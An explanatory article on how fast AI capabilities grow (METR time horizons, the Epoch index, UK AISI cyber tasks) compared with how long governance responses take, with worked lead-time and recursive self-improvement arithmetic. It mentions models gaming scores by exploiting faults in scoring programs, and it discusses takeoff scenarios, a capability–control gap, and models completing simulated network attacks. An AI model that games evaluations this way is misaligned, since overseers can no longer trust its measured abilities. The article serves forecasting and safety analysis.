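# How fast AI and human augmentation advance, and how much time that leaves for governance

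## Lead time and the intervals that make it up

Lead time, in the governance of technology, is the time between someone noticing a risk and serious harm becoming possible. Legislators, regulators and companies can use this time to put a safeguard in place. Its length depends in part on how fast the technology improves. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) release more capable systems every few months. Technologies that augment people, such as the genetic selection of embryos and implants that connect the brain to a computer, improve over years and decades, and some of their effects take a generation to appear. Lead time also depends on how soon someone able to act learns of the danger, and it is long enough only if a safeguard can be put in place before it ends.

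In a hypothetical case, an AI model shows the first weak signs of being able to break into the control systems of power stations. Its developer keeps improving it, and 24 months later its successors can do this well enough to black out a region. For the first 10 months, nobody who could act knows of the signs. Then a government's testers find them, and the legislature takes another 18 months to pass a law requiring safeguards and bring it into force. The law takes effect in month 28, four months after the blackout became possible.

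In month 24, the successors reach a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which a system could cause, or help cause, a specified serious harm. Four intervals describe the case.

| Interval | Begins when | Ends when | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to threshold (T) | the first signs of the ability exist | the ability reaches the threshold | 24 months |
| Detection delay (D) | the dangerous ability or behaviour exists (here, its first signs) | someone able to act learns of it | 10 months |
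| Lead time (L) | someone able to act learns of it | the serious harm becomes possible | 14 months |
| Response time (R) | someone able to act learns of it | an effective measure is in force | 18 months |

Lead time is the time to threshold minus the detection delay: L = T − D. A response comes in time if R ≤ L, or equivalently if D + R ≤ T. Here the response takes 18 months and the lead time is 14, so the response comes four months late. It would come in time if the legislature finished in 14 months, the testers found the signs in month 6, or the developer slowed down enough to reach the threshold in month 28.

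If the testers had found nothing until month 26, lead time would have been minus two months, and no law, however quick, could have preceded the danger. A late law can still be worth having, because the ability harms no one until somebody uses it, but people are exposed to the danger for as long as the law is late. Response time ends when a measure is *effective*, so a statute that nobody yet enforces does not end it. People in month 10 do not know that the threshold lies in month 24. If their best estimate is between month 18 and month 36, their estimated lead time is 8 to 26 months, and they have to decide whether to begin a law that will take 18 months without knowing if it will be in time.

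*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI that controls robots and other machines, proposes ways to measure such intervals. It divides governance lag into observational, institutional and distributive parts. Its proposed measures include reporting latency and institutional response time, which are close to detection delay and response time as defined here. The paper has no values for these two measures yet and leaves the measuring to pilot projects in particular sectors.

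### Doubling time

In the example, the threshold was known to be 24 months away. In practice, people have to work this out from how fast the ability is growing, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of growth. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor. The speed of exponential growth is usually expressed as the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double.

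Suppose the testers score the ability on a scale where the first model has 1 point and the threshold is 16, and the score doubles every 6 months. The score reaches the threshold after four doublings (2, 4, 8, 16), which take 24 months. In general, a quantity that starts at x₀ and has doubling time d equals x₀ · 2^(t/d) after time t, and it reaches a threshold X after time d · log₂(X/x₀).

In month 10, when the testers find the signs, the score is about 3.2, a fifth of the dangerous level. An official who projects the 2.2-point gain of those ten months in a straight line will expect the remaining 12.8 points to take almost five more years, but they take 14 months. The danger looks remote for most of the period because half of the threshold score arrives in the last six months. The ability also doubles three times in the 18 months it takes to draft the law and bring it into force, so by then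 it is eight times what it was when drafting began.

Doubling time also determines the lead time. If testers first notice an ability at a fifth of the threshold, about two and a third doublings remain. Those take 14 months if the doubling time is 6 months but only 7 if it is 3, while the legislature works no faster.

These calculations use an invented scale. Real abilities rarely have a natural unit, a score that is twice as high doesn't necessarily mean twice the danger, and exponential growth can slow down. The next section covers the rates that researchers have measured for AI.

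### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

Concern about acting too late is older than modern AI. The best-known statement of it is the "dilemma of control", which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow (quoted in Adam Thierer, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only after people have deployed it, scaled it up and arranged their habits around it. By then, some groups have an interest in keeping it. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power and the major sources of air and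 water pollution, with the history of the motor car as background.

He argues that response time grows as the technology spreads, so detecting a problem early both starts the response sooner and shortens it. If the testers had found the signs in month 6, when fewer companies depended on the model, the law might have taken 15 months instead of 18 and been in force by month 21.

The term "pacing problem" comes from writing on law and technology. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Larry Downes argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Thierer, who quotes Downes with approval, names three causes: new technologies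 build on one another and on cheaper computing, users quickly absorb new tools and expect better ones, and government has become less able to adapt.

Thierer regards Collingridge's dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem, and he distrusts the early, precautionary control it implies as a remedy. The two overlap, but the pacing problem is about relative speed, while the dilemma would trouble regulators even if a technology improved slowly, because it depends on when knowledge arrives and who has a stake by then. AI seems to raise both problems. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents them together and cites the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts capabilities that improve significantly from month to month with major legislation that typically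 takes years. It also gives an example of rules becoming less effective. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers have since learned to improve results by using more computing power when the model is answering, which such a threshold does not count.

Srivathsan Karanai Margan explains in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, written for actuaries, that regulators often delay on purpose. A rule made too early may stifle a useful technology or waste effort on one that fails, and regulators need evidence from actual use to write a good rule. Margan reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that has become unreasonable. He also thinks waiting works badly for current technologies, because they can change so much during drafting that the rules are irrelevant by the time they come into force.

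The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has a more basic objection. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, argues that most new technology leaves the law with little catching up to do, since all conduct is already subject to law: killing is murder whether the weapon is a pair of bare hands or a newly designed device. Where the law is unclear, courts can often settle the matter without a statute. In 1955 an English court had to decide when and where a contract came into being if one party accepted it by telex. There was one rule for the telephone and another for the post, and the court chose the telephone rule because telex, too, was instantaneous. Later, Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, criticised the whole image of a race, which treats law and technology as two things at measurable stages of progress. She replaced it with four specific problems:

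- a new practice may need a law of its own;
- it may be unclear how existing rules apply to it;
- existing rules may cover too much or too little;
- the reason for an old rule may have disappeared.

This matters for the arithmetic because each problem has its own response time. It may be close to zero where an old rule already fits, while the 18 months in the example are relevant where a new practice needs special legislation. One respondent to *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), an expert survey on European AI governance, expressed a similar doubt, calling the claim that regulation lags behind innovation an old argument and "not universally true".

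The historical record gives the objectors some support. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that experience since 1980 refutes the starkest form of Collingridge's dilemma, in which control always comes too late. Industrial democracies have done well where the technology was new but the route to harm was familiar, as with known pollutants. They have also done well with civil aviation and, according to the article, nuclear power, where engineers could build in several layers of protection and a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems. Even so, regulation often came after the technology was in use. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, which counts as success only because the environment could withstand the delay. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the harder cases,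 and general-purpose AI fits that description fairly well.

### Bostrom's three takeoff speeds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a much more extreme version of the timing question in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how long the "takeoff" from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability would last. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter, lists his three cases as a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes, hours or days.

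According to a reader's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), on the blog Productivity Readers, a slow takeoff gives humanity adequate time to adapt and respond. A fast takeoff gives time for neither, so the outcome depends on preparations made beforehand. In Bostrom's words, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." In a moderate takeoff, Bostrom expected some chance to respond, mostly through existing institutions and systems, but too little time to build new ones. A law that takes 18 months would fit easily into a slow takeoff, might fit into a moderate one depending on timing, and would not fit into a fast one.

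Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. He reasoned that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). He expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because it would attract money and people, and then because the AI would do most of the work of improving itself. He expected the difficulty to fall or at least hold steady.

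Grace found the case weak. A rise in effort falls far short of a single project contributing more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and she found surprisingly little relationship between public funding for renewable energy and measures of technical progress. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, adds two other doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that growing complexity might stall research. These arguments date from 2014 and 2015 and concern systems that did not yet exist. Even a milder acceleration would matter for governance. Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expects AI-driven progress to force major decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to make them, with little opportunity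 for slow trial and error.

### When the mismatch matters

It is tempting to conclude that if AI changes faster than anyone can respond, control must be slipping. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper of October 2026, write the mismatch down formally and then warn against that conclusion. Let τ_capability be the typical interval between consequential changes to the AI systems in use, and τ_response the time needed to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. The mismatch is

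τ_capability < τ_response.

Lead time concerns one danger and one deadline, whereas R ≤ L concerns a series of successive changes. If a consequential change reaches users every 4 months and an adequate response takes 12 months, two more changes arrive before the response to the first is ready, and a third arrives just as that response takes effect.

That can be harmless, for two reasons that the paper gives. Existing restrictions may already cover the change: a rule that no AI system may operate a power station without human authorisation applies to the tenth version as much as to the first. Deployment can also wait. A developer that holds back each version until the safeguards are ready has lengthened τ_capability to match τ_response, however fast its research moves. (Waiting helps only with harms that need deployment. It does nothing about a model that thieves copy, or one that does damage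 while its developer is still testing it.)

Sienicki and Sienicki define a separate quantity, the capability–control gap, as the consequential capabilities of AI minus society's capacity to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control, but a difference in timing alone does not show that it is widening, because the size of each change also matters. Safety also depends on the margin at the start, so a widening gap may remain safe for a long time, and a constant one may have been unsafe all along. They add that nobody has a common scale for capability and control, so the gap is a way to organise questions and cannot yet be measured.

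They are equally careful about the claim that institutions will adapt. Aviation, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. These examples show that adaptation is possible, but they don't show whether the safeguards for a particular AI system will be adequate when people start to use it.

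## How fast AI systems improve

In the power-station example, the ability doubled every 6 months on an invented scale. Researchers have built real scales for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Three of them cover enough models to give a rate of improvement: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber task lengths.

### METR's time horizon

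METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long people take over it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the current estimates, explains how the organisation makes them:

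1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with much the same instructions and tools as the people had. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating.
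3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written as

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^k

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% horizon, and k a number that says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR first reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. Those two points give a k of about 0.8. On the same curve, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would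 need many more very short tasks to measure them, so that figure is only a rough guide to what high reliability costs.

A two-hour horizon doesn't measure how long the model works. When AI agents (models that act through software tools) finish a task, they usually do so several times faster than a person. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task.

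In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of 228 tasks. The 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

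How fast the horizon doubles depends on where the trend starts. METR's January figures, which predate a March 2026 correction to its statistics, are 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 by a third to a half and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

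### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare AI models. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near full marks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model has an unknown ability C. Each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

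score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and Epoch looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known results together. A model needn't have taken every test. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard benchmark, the middling model connects the other two.

Epoch scores GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace has held up since that analysis. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cites an Epoch figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. It also reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal index, which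 uses a different mix of tests.

A point on the ECI has no everyday meaning, so the index has no doubling time of its own. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports that among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon came with a gain of about five points. By that conversion, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and the pre-2024 pace of roughly 8 points a year means one every 7.5 months. Both figures are close to METR's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the conversion comes from METR's own measurements.

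The speed-up may not extend to every kind of work. Epoch AI found it on three measures that depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI companies train their models on such problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training process rewards the correct ones. Epoch found no comparable speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The rate also differs between companies. METR's November 2026 study found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

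### The UK institute's cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, applies the time-horizon method to hacking. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system, for example by attacking a website or working out how a program works without seeing its source code. Experts have been timed on over a third of the tasks, and AISI uses expert estimates of how long the rest would take. It focuses on the 80% horizon and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that under this limit Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

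In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0. Four doublings would take 32 months at the November rate and about 19 at the February rate. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

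AISI also fitted its own line to METR's 80% horizons for software. The table compares the estimates, with the ECI converted by Naam's rule.

| Measure | Trend since | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% horizon | 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, 50% horizon | 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, 50% horizon | 2024 | 89 days |
| METR's data fitted by AISI, 80% horizon | late 2024 | 4.2 months (about 128 days) |
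| AISI, 80% cyber horizon, before the two newest models | late 2024 | 4.7 months (about 143 days) |
| ECI, converted to an 80% horizon | late 2024 | 4.3 months (about 130 days) |

The 89-day figure is an outlier among the recent estimates. It covers models only through 2025, while AISI's fit to METR's data extends into spring 2026 and gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. A little over four months therefore seems the best-supported doubling time for software tasks.

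### From a rate to a date

The formula from the power-station example turns these rates into dates:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

Take the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 as the present level, and a working month as the threshold. A working year of 2,000 hours makes a month of about 167 hours. The ratio is 167 ÷ 12, or about 13.9, and its base-2 logarithm is 3.8, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times. That takes about

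- 340 days at a doubling time of 89 days, which ends in January 2027;
- 500 days at 131 days, which ends in June 2027;
- 790 days at 207 days, which ends in April 2028.

The 207-day figure represents the long-run pace. It falls between the 196 days of METR's full series and the seven months of its original paper.

Even if the trend holds, these dates are less precise than they look, because the 12-hour figure they start from is uncertain. Cotra gives it a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The next table repeats the calculation from both ends of that interval.

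| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 440 days | 340 days | 120 days |
| 131 days | 650 days | 500 days | 175 days |
| 207 days | 1,030 days | 790 days | 280 days |

These dates range from June 2026 to about December 2028. Someone planning in February 2026 for a law that takes 18 months would have had enough time in three of the nine cases.

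The human task times used to calculate the horizons add more uncertainty. METR treats the average time for a task as exactly known, although sometimes only a few people attempted the task and some of them failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published by a pseudonymous forum author in November 2026, carried this uncertainty through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days per doubling. The author couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling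 time.

Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not make it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Frontier models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so a trend that includes those years may overstate how fast models will progress from 12-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks.

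Nobody knows how long the growth will stay exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It sees no sign of the levelling-off that would justify an S-shaped curve. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, attributes much of the recent gain to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because that spending can't keep rising as fast once it takes up a sizable part of the computing budget. The ECI shows no such slowdown yet, as of September 2026. Growth could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research that improves AI.

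Even if AI systems reach a month-long horizon on METR's kind of task on the predicted date, that wouldn't show that they had crossed a capability threshold, because nobody has established what length of task corresponds to a specified serious harm. AISI makes the same reservation about its cyber trend.

### Limits of the tests

METR's tests have too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. The January set has only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. If a model completes nearly all the long tasks, there are too few failures to show how long a task must be before the model's success rate falls to the chosen threshold, so estimates of that length are very uncertain. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

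New tests have not stayed useful for long. METR more than doubled its number of long tasks, from 14 to 31, on 29 January 2026. It published the 16-hour warning on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so the enlarged set had been hard enough for the best models for just over three months.

AISI's cyber tasks stayed useful as a measure for only a little longer. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Even under the token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, although this understates what they can do.

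AISI's harder exercises, which it calls cyber ranges, require a model to carry out a whole attack on a small simulated company network. The network has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to it. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one of the two ranges, a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed the other, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, which no model had done before.

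Replacing such tests is slow because people have to do the tasks first. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that each take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled labour.

Results also depend on how the testers treat cheating. A model may get a passing score without solving the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR uses software to search for such runs, and several reviewers decide how to score them. Suppose a model seems to complete 60% of 3-hour tasks, but the reviewers decide that a sixth of those successes were cheating. Its success rate falls to 50%, so its horizon is 3 hours. If the reviewers had counted those runs, its horizon would have been nearly 5 hours, assuming its success rate drops with task length as steeply as GPT-5's.

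A 50% success rate is too low for most work that has to be reliable. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, a gap of two and a half doublings. If that ratio holds for later models and horizons double every 131 days, models will reach a month-long horizon at 80% about 320 days after they reach one at 50%. Misuse doesn't always require reliability, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. But repeated attempts help only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds, and GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon.

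METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that all of METR's original tasks were in software engineering or research. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The original tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

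### Measured ability and real work

AI companies have begun to publish how well their models do the work their staff assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

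The results vary a good deal by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research. According to TechRadar, the company's agents often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

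Naam uses these figures to argue that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do. He estimates the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and, from similar data, 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that start from the ECI and METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from the benchmark trend.

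Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, such as freelancers or recent hires. A specialist who already knows the project can be much faster. Naam cites an estimate that this difference alone could account for a factor of up to 10. If it accounts for the full factor of 10 at OpenAI, a factor of about 3.3 remains. That is less than two doublings, or seven to eight months of progress at the recent pace.

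His claim that growth is slow depends on using the 80% horizon. OpenAI's four percentages are enough for a rough check. If each group of tasks is placed at its middle length (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and METR's type of curve is drawn through the results, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubles roughly every five months, not much slower than on the benchmarks. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because success rates fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. Two groups of tasks are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% horizons are far below the shortest task in either group, but the calculation suggests that agents are quickly getting better at long research tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

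Some biases in the real-work figures make the models look worse than they are. Agents sometimes fail because researchers gave them an ambiguous or impossible task or because their tools failed, and Naam adjusts his OpenAI estimate upwards for this. People may also hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would hold the success rate down while the models improve. Benchmarks make the models look better than they are, because they consist largely of problems that a program can score, and companies can train models on such problems.

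METR has tried to narrow this gap with new tests of public models, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The tests add much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

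In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at such tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Verbal ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

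## How AI-assisted research changes the speed

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, so the rates in the previous section may change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing model training, and research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next. A model that writes code and runs experiments lets researchers test more ideas in a month. Some of those ideas lead sooner to a better model, which then helps more with building its successor. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, and it is "full" when no human takes part.

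Anthropic doesn't claim to have reached that point. The company says its Claude models match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments and can find their own way to solve loosely described engineering problems, but are still much worse than people at choosing goals.

### When progress speeds itself up

Faster research doesn't always mean faster progress, because good ideas may become harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of capability makes research s times as fast, but that each new doubling takes b times as much research as the one before. The length of each doubling is then r times the length of the last, where

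r = b / s

If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last and makes research 1.25 times as fast, r is 1.2. Progress slows, with each doubling taking a fifth longer than the one before, even though AI keeps speeding up research. If each doubling instead makes research 1.875 times as fast, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before.

When the first doubling takes d months, the first n doublings take

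d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds d / (1 − r). With a first doubling of 4 months and an r of 0.8, all the doublings fit within 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 months. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| r | First 4 doublings | First 10 doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.8 months | 17.9 months | within 20 months |
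| 0.9 | 13.8 months | 26.1 months | within 40 months |
| 1 | 16 months | 40 months | no bound |
| 1.1 | 18.6 months | 63.7 months | no bound |

The cases look much alike at first. Two doublings take 8 months if r is 1 and 7.2 months if r is 0.8. That difference of about three and a half weeks is smaller than the uncertainty in any of the measured doubling times. By the tenth doubling, the difference is almost two years.

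The 20-month bound assumes that r stays at 0.8, which would require the eleventh doubling to take 13 days. If training a model takes several weeks, r has to rise before then, so the bound doesn't mean that AI becomes infinitely capable in month 20. Until r rose, a value below 1 could still produce a great deal of progress in a short period.

Nobody has measured r directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), published in METR's *Notes* series of short research updates, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new economic model of AI research. They ask whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, which here means whether r is below 1.

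### What limits the feedback

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which people spend 40 writing code and 60 planning, waiting for experiments, interpreting results and checking work. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the coding takes 5 hours and the whole project takes 65, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the other 60 hours would limit the speed-up to about 1.7 times.

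The factor of eight comes from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In the example, the team would produce only 1.5 times as much code, because it finishes only 1.5 times as many projects. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that people now choose work that uses far more code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree. Claude checked his mathematics, but no other person did.

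The quality of AI-written code is a reasonable worry. In March 2026, METR reported on fixes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well models fix faults in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. If people have to find the fixes that should be rejected, review takes up some of the time that faster coding saves.

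Computing power is another limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast at a leading company but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and labour is only one input to better algorithms, along with computing power for experiments. Better algorithms, in turn, account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

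Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar conversion for all research labour, not only engineering. If Claude Mythos Preview had made that labour four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Assuming the same relationship holds at other speeds, overall progress is roughly the labour speed-up raised to the power 0.4. Doubling the pace of progress would then require labour to be about 5.6 times as fast. This extrapolates from a single estimate, but it gives a way to compare claims about productivity with claims about progress.

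### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, interviewed staff about 15 times, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

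The study estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This ratio is an acceleration factor, the current rate of progress divided by an earlier reference rate. At 1.9, progress that used to take two years takes 24 ÷ 1.9 = 12.6 months. It takes 16 months at the low end of the interval and 8.6 months at the high end.

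If the developer in the power-station example worked 1.9 times as fast from the start, its models would reach the threshold in month 12.6 instead of month 24. The 18-month law would then be late even if the testers found the signs on the first day.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so the true uncertainty is wider. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, progress that used to take two years would still take almost 22 months. METR's overall judgement, based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised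 by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and its team wasn't unanimous.

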